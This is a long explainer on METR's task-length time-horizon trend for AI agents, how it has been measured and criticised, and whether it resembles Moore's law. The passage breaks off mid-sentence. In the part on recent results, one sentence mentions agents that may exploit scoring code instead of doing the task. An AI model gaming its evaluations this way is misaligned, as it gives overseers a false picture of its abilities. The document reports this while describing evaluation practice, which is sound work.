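# "Moore's law for AI agents": METR's task-length doubling trend and what the comparison supports

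## What METR measured, and who called it a Moore's law

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, running in a loop to take many steps without help. In its announcement, METR called the result "a kind of" Moore's law for AI agents. The original Moore's law describes the repeated doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The phrase spread within days, and the trend became a common basis for forecasts of advanced AI.

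In the social-media thread that announced the result, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) described its work as developing tests for capabilities that "could threaten catastrophic harm to society" (METR, 2025). Much of that worry concerns systems that can carry out long projects alone, an ability that the benchmarks of the time did little to measure. Models were beating experts on exam questions but still could not do the work of a remote assistant. They also reached top scores on new benchmarks so quickly that no single scale covered everything from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to the reasoning models of 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, proposed the time people take to complete a task as that scale. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already suggested grading AI systems by how long a human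 expert would need to match them, and Kwa and colleagues turned a version of that idea into a measurement.

### From stopwatch to time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take one to thirty seconds, such as picking from four file names the one most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, and take from a minute to around thirty hours. The last seven are research-engineering problems, each rated at eight hours. One task in the middle of the range takes 56 minutes and involves writing a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. Code scores every task automatically, which keeps the measurement cheap and repeatable but limits it to work that code can score.

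METR then collected more than 800 timed human attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. Outside contractors with about five years' experience on average did the longer tasks, and METR's own staff did the very short ones. METR usually defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times for successful attempts, because these times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

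Counting only successful attempts may make the recorded lengths of the longest tasks too short. More than half of the attempts at these tasks often failed, and the people who finished were presumably the quicker ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this bias and expected it to understate what the models can do.

The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and each run counted as a success or a failure. For every model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to its success rate against the logarithm of human time:

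p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length in human working time at which the model should succeed half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The method adapts item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. That theory infers a question's difficulty from the answers people give, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the result is in units of time, which are easy to understand.

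Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of early 2025, was the strongest in the paper. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at around 50 minutes in the abstract and 59 minutes in the body. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times in five, was about 15 minutes. The 59-minute and 15-minute figures are enough to calculate the steepness of the curve. With natural logarithms, β is very close to 1, so the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). The model should then complete about 94% of tasks that take a person four minutes, half of those that take 59 minutes and roughly a fifth of those that take four hours. METR's blog post of the same day, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave a rougher summary for the models of the time, with success rates of nearly 100% on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% on tasks over about four hours.

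By the same arithmetic, if the horizon doubles from one hour to two and the steepness of the success curve stays the same, success on a one-hour task rises from 50% to about 67%. That is a large gain, but it doesn't make the new model twice as good at that task.

### The headline result

Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for each of 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. The 80% horizons were far shorter but doubled every 213 days, so using 50% instead of 80% hardly affects the trend.

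The researchers trusted the slope more than any single point on the line. If the tasks in the suite are easier than is typical for their length, every model's horizon will be overestimated by about the same factor, which raises the line without changing its slope. METR calculated that a tenfold error in all the horizons would move the date at which AI reaches a given task length by only about two years, since a factor of ten is a little over three doublings.

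The slope is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. In the paper's own checks, the doubling time was 191 days for models from 2023 to 2025 when the very short tasks were excluded, close to the main result. It was about three months for models from 2024 alone, and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug fixes from open-source projects. The researchers suspected that the human time estimates for that benchmark were too low on the easy problems, which would make the doubling time look too short. METR's public summary therefore gave a wide range, one to four doublings a year. METR has kept measuring since, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

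Kwa and colleagues also examined how closely their tidy tasks resembled real work. They scored the longer ones for "messiness", giving a task one point for each of 16 features it had, such as a changing environment or unclear scoring. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point cut success by roughly 8%, but the agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This is decent evidence that mild messiness does not change the trend, but almost no evidence about work as messy as research, because the suite contained no such tasks.

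The NeurIPS machine-learning conference published the paper later that year under a new title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The added word, "Software", fits the tasks in the suite. The newest model in that version, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the doubling time was still about seven months.

### What an hour means here

Many readers mistook the horizon for the time an AI can work before it fails. The newsletter The Neuron said the study measured AI "endurance", or how long a model can stay focused before failing, and that this endurance doubles every seven months. The mistake is easy to make because "an AI that can do one-hour tasks" sounds like an AI that works for an hour.

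METR says on its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can work. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row has still only done one-hour tasks by METR's definition, because a thousand people could have split the work between them. A task counts as long when its parts depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault.

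A result in a later version of the paper supports the same point. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human contractors, who were paid for up to eight hours on a task, and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. Professional programmers can handle longer tasks than that. The researchers attributed the low figure to their payment scheme, which rewarded people for giving up early and moving on, and they warned against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

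According to METR, the 50% means something between solving half of all tasks of that length every time and having an even chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

A task's length also depends on who does it. The contractors were new to each problem, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

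### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965, when *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of the chip industry. He wrote that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he saw no reason for this to stop for at least a decade. He estimated that a chip could hold 65,000 components by 1975, a forecast he later called a wild extrapolation. His count was the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest to produce, so cost was part of the observation from the start.

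In 1975 Moore revised his forecast, expecting the number of components on a chip to double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that. Shortly afterwards Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, popularised the name "Moore's law". Most people now use it to mean the two-year version. Some cite a third figure, 18 months, which comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance rather than the number of components. All three figures describe a trend, not a law of nature, and the chip industry later adopted that trend as a target.

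A quantity that doubles every n months grows by a factor of 2^(12/n) each year. That factor is about 1.4 for a two-year doubling time and about 3.3 for a seven-month one. Over six years, the span of METR's original data, a quantity grows by a factor of 8 at the first rate and about 1,250 at the second.

The gap between the two growth rates depends on which version of Moore's law is used. Moore's 1965 rate was one doubling a year, the bottom of METR's range of one to four. The top of that range would be sixteenfold growth a year. The two trends also track different quantities, parts on a chip and hours of human work, so the ratio of their rates means little until someone shows that the quantities are comparable.

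### How the phrase travelled

METR made the comparison itself. Its thread of 19 March 2025 opened by asking when AI systems would be able to carry out long projects independently, then said, "we find a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'". METR put the phrase in quotation marks and hedged it with "a kind of". Neither the paper nor the blog post METR published the same day mentions Moore. METR used the label to publicize the work, not as a scientific claim, and offered no argument that its trend and Moore's law share a cause.

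Newsletters quickly picked up the comparison and dropped the hedge. On 21 March, ExoBrain (2025) listed research suggesting that AI capabilities "are experiencing a new Moore's law" among its themes of the week. The Rundown AI's *AI's Moore's Law emerges* described capabilities as "following 'Moore's Law'", while Superhuman AI's *Claude finally gets search* included an item headed "Study finds a 'Moore's Law' for AI agents" and pointed out that seven months is shorter than two years.

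The entrepreneur Dharmesh Shah, who was building a platform for AI agents called agent.ai, promoted the phrase in his newsletter that month. He wrote that there was now a Moore's law for AI agents and that it was "happening more than three times faster". This is right as a ratio of doubling times, since Moore's law's 24 months is about 3.4 times METR's 7. But Shah also told his readers that the *capabilities* of AI were doubling, and that an agent built today would be twice as capable by the end of the year. METR had measured only task length. General capability has no unit in which it could double, and the success rates worked out above show how far it can diverge from task length.

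The explainer site AI Digest used the phrase as a title, *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, without quotation marks or a "kind of". The text is more careful. It defines task length by the time human professionals take, and the March 2026 version gives a recent doubling time of four months alongside the original seven, with a warning that an estimate from one year's data is less robust. A widely shared post by the account AISafetyMemes used the phrase in much the same unhedged way. *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) quoted that post in July 2025 as proof that AI progress was itself accelerating. More sceptical readers also took up the comparison, observing that Moore's law is also a trend plotted against time and asking what mechanism drives either trend.

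Established news outlets were slower to adopt the label. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025), which drew on a report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described AI progress as "far outpacing Moore's law". That phrase compares two speeds but doesn't call the new trend a law. The article also restated Moore's law as a doubling in the power of chips every two years, which combines Moore's interval with the quantity House described. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, used the phrase "exponential trajectory" and noted that people had often misinterpreted the original plot. It gave that plot a doubling time of four months, compared with seven in March 2025.

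## Has the doubling time held? Repeated measurements and re-analyses

The time horizon has kept doubling, and it now doubles faster than METR's original figure of every seven months. That figure covers 2019 to early 2025 and implies about 3.3-fold growth a year. For models from 2024 and 2025, the doubling time is about four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR's latest figure, from November 2026, is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, a four-month one by 512, and a 3.6-month one by 1,024.

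### The readings by date

Kwa and colleagues had seen hints of a faster pace in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on METR's later results, notes that these rested on only six data points. By August 2025, more data were available. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, equivalent to 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold growth per year. He had thought a jump to an eight-hour horizon was possible by that summer, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, so he judged progress somewhat faster than before but not much faster. His doubling time for 2024 is about twice the three months that Kwa and colleagues had found for the same year, which suggests that one year's models provide only weak evidence about the trend.

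By then METR was running short of hard tasks. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. On 29 January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Individual models' horizons changed, which METR attributed mostly to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to its new testing software.

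The table gives METR's figures for five models. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two come from a comment on shash42's LessWrong forum post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) and from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Date in METR's log | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
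| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) |

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of around five hours on the enlarged suite. At face value, that is a doubling time of two months. But a four-month doubling time would have predicted 7.7 hours for Opus 4.6, and a seven-month one 6.4 hours, both well within the interval. A single measurement of a horizon this long cannot distinguish the old trend from the new one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has few very long tasks, their human times are more often guesses, and the best models now solve so much of the suite that little is left to separate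 them.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That month the page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring code instead of doing the task.

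The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026 used a new set of tasks, TH2, and produced the 3.6-month doubling time. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with some open-ended work that calls for judgment. The new doubling time is equivalent to tenfold yearly growth, the same rate *METR Time Horizons* had already found using Time Horizon 1.1, so growth has not newly accelerated. That commentary expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November figure gives no sign of a slowdown yet.

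### Is the growth exponential?

METR compares three curves on its results page, using models from early 2019 to March 2025. A linear trend would add the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic trend would reach infinity on a definite date. The exponential fits much better than either. METR also considered a logistic trend, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, but rejected it because nothing in the data showed growth slowing. When the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

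This comparison ends where the pace changed. A fixed seven-month doubling time does not fit the AI models of 2024 to 2026. Their results could follow a faster exponential that began around 2024, or a superexponential trend, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four reasonable trend models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The four predicted the results about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. The drop in doubling time from four months to 3.6 doesn't show which trend is right, because a 10% change is too small to distinguish from the effect of new tasks.

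The 80% horizons give the trend less independent support than they appear to. METR (2026) explained in a January note that its fitted curve has only two parameters, so the top and bottom cannot move separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without becoming any worse at easy tasks. If every model's curve were equally steep, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times would match by construction. METR lets the steepness vary between models, so the close match in the original paper (213 days against 212) is still some evidence for the trend, but weaker evidence than a second measurement would be.

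### How good are the human times?

Every horizon depends on the lengths METR assigns to its tasks. Nathan Witkin criticized those lengths in *Against the METR graph* (2026), an essay in the AI publication Transformer. Few people had attempted each task, and METR had recruited many of them through its own professional network, so they were hardly a representative sample of programmers. METR also paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. Solutions to some of the tasks were public, so a model might have seen them in training.

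The complaint about sample size is hard to dispute. *How to game the METR plot* drew wide attention to the fact that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours. Two of the leading models of 2025, o3 and GPT-5, have horizons in that range, so their positions on the chart depended largely on those few tasks.

The effect of the pay on the recorded times is less clear. METR says it asked people to finish as quickly as possible, and Kwa and colleagues thought their payment scheme tempted people to give up early. Slow work would make the recorded times too long, while early quitting would tend to make them too short because METR averages only the successful attempts.

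METR accepts that its task lengths are probably too long for an expert who already knows the work. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between the contractors and METR's own engineers held for every task, all the horizons would shrink by the same factor when measured against such experts. GPT-5's horizon would fall from two hours and 17 minutes to between 8 and 27 minutes. That is a large correction for anyone who wants to know which jobs an AI can take over from an experienced employee.

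### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

The same correction would not change the doubling time, since an error common to all tasks shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. At a four-month doubling time, a 5- to 18-fold error shifts the date at which models reach a given true task length by about 9 to 17 months.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the recorded length is c · t^k, where t is the true length, c is a constant and k is above 1, so that METR exaggerates long tasks more than short ones. Taking logarithms multiplies every horizon's distance along the scale by k, and

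measured doubling time = true doubling time / k

If k were 1.1, a true doubling time of 4.4 months would be measured as 4 months. For that to happen, the exaggeration would only have to double between one-minute tasks and 16-hour tasks.

The drift would have to be much larger to explain the whole acceleration. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings and a seven-month one gives about 3.4, so the exaggeration would have to grow almost sixfold over the range of task lengths that models crossed in those two years. The gap between contractors and METR's engineers is easily that big, but it would have to be nearly absent on shorter tasks and fully present on longer ones. The opposite is at least as plausible, since learning an unfamiliar codebase takes up a larger share of a short job than of a long one. METR would then exaggerate the length of short tasks most, and the true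 doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

Errors tied to a model's release date can also change the slope of the trend. If newer models are more likely to have trained on public solutions, their measured horizons rise for a reason unrelated to skill. Witkin's point about public solutions is therefore a more serious challenge to the trend than his point about hourly pay.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made its trend too steep. The error was in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme values. METR (2026) reported in a note that month that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. It also warned that results become more sensitive to such modeling choices as models master the task suite. A 20% cut at the end of a two-year trend, with the start unchanged, would lengthen a four-month doubling time only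 to about 4.2 months.

### The re-analyses of autumn 2026

Two re-analyses quantify these concerns. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times that METR uses as task lengths. METR treats each length as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty in the estimates of the horizons and the doubling time, and also tried counting the failed human attempts.

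The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, much less than the horizons did. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%; Kwa and colleagues had expected an increase. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to only about five months of progress at the recent pace.

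If stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, METR would have recorded those tasks as too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. This bias remains untested, though ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. METR says the contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, so skill varied with the kind of task and may also have varied with task length.

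In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined another of METR's assumptions, that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for an AI. They replaced the straight line implied by this assumption with a flexible curve, fitted jointly to 26 models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

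They tested this by sorting the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results for each group with curves fitted to the other four. Their versions beat an improved form of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely of the GPT-4 generation. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, so the flat stretch casts little doubt on the readings from 2025 and 2026.

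Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to fit the horizons, so neither forces them onto a smooth trend. They also estimated each model's general ability on the suite, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are a poor guide to what a model can do.

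Their data also suggest that repeated runs on the same task add little information. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running an agent six times on each of 14 tasks yields 84 results but not much more information than 14 results would, so adding tasks would help far more than adding runs.

METR has since added longer tasks. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had described a risk with such tasks, because they saw no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate beyond the roughly 30 hours that the old suite covered. If difficulty barely rises among tasks that take people weeks, a modest gain in ability would make horizons shoot up, while a steep rise in difficulty would make steady progress look like a stall. Human times for tasks this long are also mostly too expensive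 to measure, so the newest part of the trend is more vulnerable to tilting errors than the part the two re-analyses tested.

### Other benchmarks

Evidence from other benchmarks could help if it does not share the same faults. METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, applied the method to nine benchmarks. The median doubling time was about four months, but individual doubling times ranged from 2.5 months (28-fold growth a year) to 17 months (1.6-fold). The horizons also differed widely between fields. The method worked badly on video understanding because the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed.

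Witkin did not accept this as independent confirmation. In a reply to readers of his Transformer essay, he argued that many of the other benchmarks relied on guesses of how long tasks take humans, used similarly unrealistic tasks and were targets that AI companies trained for. He is right that nine benchmarks with shared flaws are weaker evidence than nine independent ones. But guessed times alone would not necessarily change the slope of the trend. Training is the stronger objection because it could raise newer models' scores on all the benchmarks at once.

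*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a similar speed-up in three measures of progress, though one of them was METR's own time horizon. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautioned that work whose quality is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. A further benchmark, WeirdML V2, in which models work without external tools, showed no comparable speed-up, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

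## Is the comparison with Moore's law sound? The theoretical arguments

METR's task-length trend could continue for years and still be a poor match for Moore's law. Moore counted components and tied the count to their cost, while METR measures task length, which is less well defined, and leaves cost out of its chart. Researchers also disagree about what drives the doubling and why agents fail more often on long tasks.

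### Can hours measure difficulty?

Moore's law tracks the number of components on a chip, a physical quantity that engineers can count. METR has no such direct measure of task difficulty, so it uses human working time as a proxy. The height of each point on METR's chart is therefore a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of AI hype, admired METR's tasks but called the vertical axis arbitrary. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, and increases if the script is unfamiliar. They thought one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another could give it 20 minutes, where METR had found four minutes. Songwriting was an even worse case, because averaging the half a decade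 Leonard Cohen worked on and off on "Hallelujah" with the afternoon Bob Dylan took for some songs would not describe how hard it is to write a song.

The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence against the trend than it seems. The range of 30 seconds to 20 minutes is a factor of 40, or a little over five doublings, which is a serious error in any one horizon. But an error of the same factor in every model's horizon would not change the doubling time.

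The songwriting example is harder to answer, because in some kinds of work human time may barely predict whether an AI will succeed. It predicts success well overall on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time is therefore a sensible axis for some fields but not others, and each field has to be checked separately.

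Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubted that one scale could cover different kinds of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but Amundsen's feat was not three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is difficult in a different way from factoring an enormous number or talking a head of state out of a war. Scholl also suggested checking whether time horizons help explain why some people achieve more than others. He couldn't think of a sense in which Isaac Newton was productive because he had a long time horizon.

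In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein said that existing benchmarks already measured expertise, and that models could solve olympiad problems yet struggle to book a flight. METR wanted a narrower measure that set expertise aside and came closer to the number of actions a task requires. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation might each take a competent person a couple of minutes, so both would count as equally long. Rein accepted that this was speculative and said METR had not tried every alternative measure.

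Rein's answer deals with Shannon and Amundsen, but only by treating the horizon as a measure of one ingredient of ability. That is a smaller claim than the phrase "Moore's law for AI agents" implies.

The choice of unit also affects whether progress looks exponential. In METR's formula, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon and t is the length of the task. When β is near 1, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling the horizon doubles the odds on every task. Exam statisticians usually measure ability by the logarithm of those odds, and on that scale the same progress is linear. Moore's law counts components, but ability has no natural unit of that kind, so the growth in task length is exponential but the growth in the agents' ability is not necessarily so.

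### Predicting without a theory

A reader of Scholl's essay replied that a trend can be useful before anyone can explain it. The best-known example in AI is scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power and data. Lower error has also brought better performance on a vast range of other tasks, though this doesn't follow from any basic theory. By this argument, METR's trend needs a good record of prediction but not a coherent definition of difficulty.

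Scholl broadly agreed, but thought that scaling laws had more evidence behind them, and that even they are little help in predicting when AI will gain a particular ability. He compared forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Canoes came before spaceships, but knowing when canoes appeared does not help predict when spaceships would.

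The reply is right that Marcus and Davis went too far when they said a flawed axis rules out prediction, since many useful indicators are crude. But scaling laws have an advantage over METR's trend because they relate performance to inputs that developers control. A company can train several small models, use them to predict the error of a large one, and then build the large one to check the prediction. METR's chart relates performance to time, so nobody can test its forecasts early.

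### The price of an hour's work

Moore's 1965 observation took cost into account, but METR's trend does not. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, explains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR keeps running a model until more spending stops improving its results, so the horizon shows the best the model can do at almost any price. Ord worried that the chart might be turning into the Formula 1 of AI, showing what is possible at costs few users would pay.

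Ord estimated those costs in December 2025 from a METR chart of horizon against spending. He calculated a price per hour of human work by dividing each model's spending by the horizon it reached. At their most economical, OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour and xAI's Grok 4 about 40 cents, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost far more close to their full horizons. GPT-5 cost about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 about $350. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that those costs were rising exponentially. He warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models using the older o1, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

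His method probably overstates the cost for another reason. The spending shown on METR's chart is a cap on what an agent may spend on any one task. If raising the cap from $10 to $50 lets an agent finish some eight-hour tasks, and these successes lift its fitted horizon to two hours, then dividing $50 by two hours treats the cost of eight-hour tasks as the cost of a two-hour task.

Costs appear much lower in METR's run records. Successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend from one leading model to the next. Even with costs capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the recent doubling time is still around three months. Rein similarly estimated that running METR's agents on long tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert, because the agents were limited to about eight million tokens (the word fragments that models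 read and write). He expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually, however.

The evidence is against Ord's fear that the trend depends on ever higher hourly costs, but the trend still differs from Moore's law. Computing became cheap because each time chip makers fit twice as many components on a chip for a similar price, the cost per component halved. METR's trend shows agents taking on longer tasks at a roughly constant discount to human pay. If an agent always costs 3% of human pay, a task twice as long costs twice as much.

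### What grows with the calendar

A date causes nothing, so each trend needs an explanation in terms of something that grows over time. For chips, one candidate is Wright's law. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that every doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the cost of the next one by about the same percentage:

cost = a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number built so far, and a and b are constants. If N grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(gt), then cost falls exponentially too, in proportion to e^(−bgt). The chip industry's output did grow roughly exponentially, so Wright's law predicts a trend very similar to Moore's law. When production slows, however, Wright's law predicts slower improvement, while a trend based only on time continues at the same rate.

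For agents, computing power or training data might take the place of production. Suppose the horizon h is proportional to D^c, where D is the amount of some such input. If D grew fourfold a year while the horizon grew tenfold, c would be about 1.7. If growth in D then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would double only about once a year, even though developers were turning inputs into ability as well as before. These growth rates for D are illustrative, since nobody has established which input matters most, but they show how a trend can slow without any new technical obstacle.

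Inputs have grown. Ord estimates that over the seven years of METR's data, models became 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generated per task rose about 100,000-fold. Rein told AXRP that he views the trend as closer to an economic model than to a benchmark result, because competing firms keep putting more resources into better models. He had been "extremely skeptical" of plotting progress against time because he expected the labs' haphazard decisions to hide any pattern. He also acknowledged that if growing investment is causing the trend, the economy may not be able to fund ever larger data centers.

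Moore's law probably also lasted because the industry aimed at it. Chip designers and equipment makers planned for the next doubling, and a company that missed it risked falling behind its rivals. AI developers aim instead at automatically checkable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Scholl suspects that the focus on checkable tasks distorts every benchmark. A problem with a known test for success tends to be easier than one without, and companies can train models on the test until they pass it.

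An industry that aims at more components per chip gets them, but one that aims at checkable tasks gets models whose skill at those tasks may not carry over to other work. METR's November 2026 tests suggest that it carries over only in part. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

The rapid growth of reinforcement learning, together with rising investment, is the most likely cause of the recent fast pace, and it makes the trend look less durable than Moore's law. Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly only while it used a small part of computing budgets, which is why *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown.

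### Do agents have a half-life?

Engineers knew how they were fitting more components on a chip, mainly by making each one smaller. An equivalent for agents would explain why they fail on long tasks and what changes when they improve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple answer: for each minute a person would need, an agent has the same chance of failing. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance,

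S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. This is what one would expect if a task were a chain of steps and any failed step ruined the whole. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do one-day tasks doesn't amount to being able to do two-day tasks.

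Solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p as T · log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon should be 0.32T and the 99% horizon about 0.014T, or one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. A 70-fold increase takes just over six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on a given task about three and a half years after reaching 50%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap would be 22 months.

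In this model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. This would explain why METR found nearly identical doubling times for its 50% and 80% horizons.

METR's data fit the half-life model only roughly. Under that model, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about four times as long, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The ratio was higher for later models. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) listed METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. METR's figures for o3 at the time were 92 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6.

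Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted new evidence from another researcher's fits of a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail:

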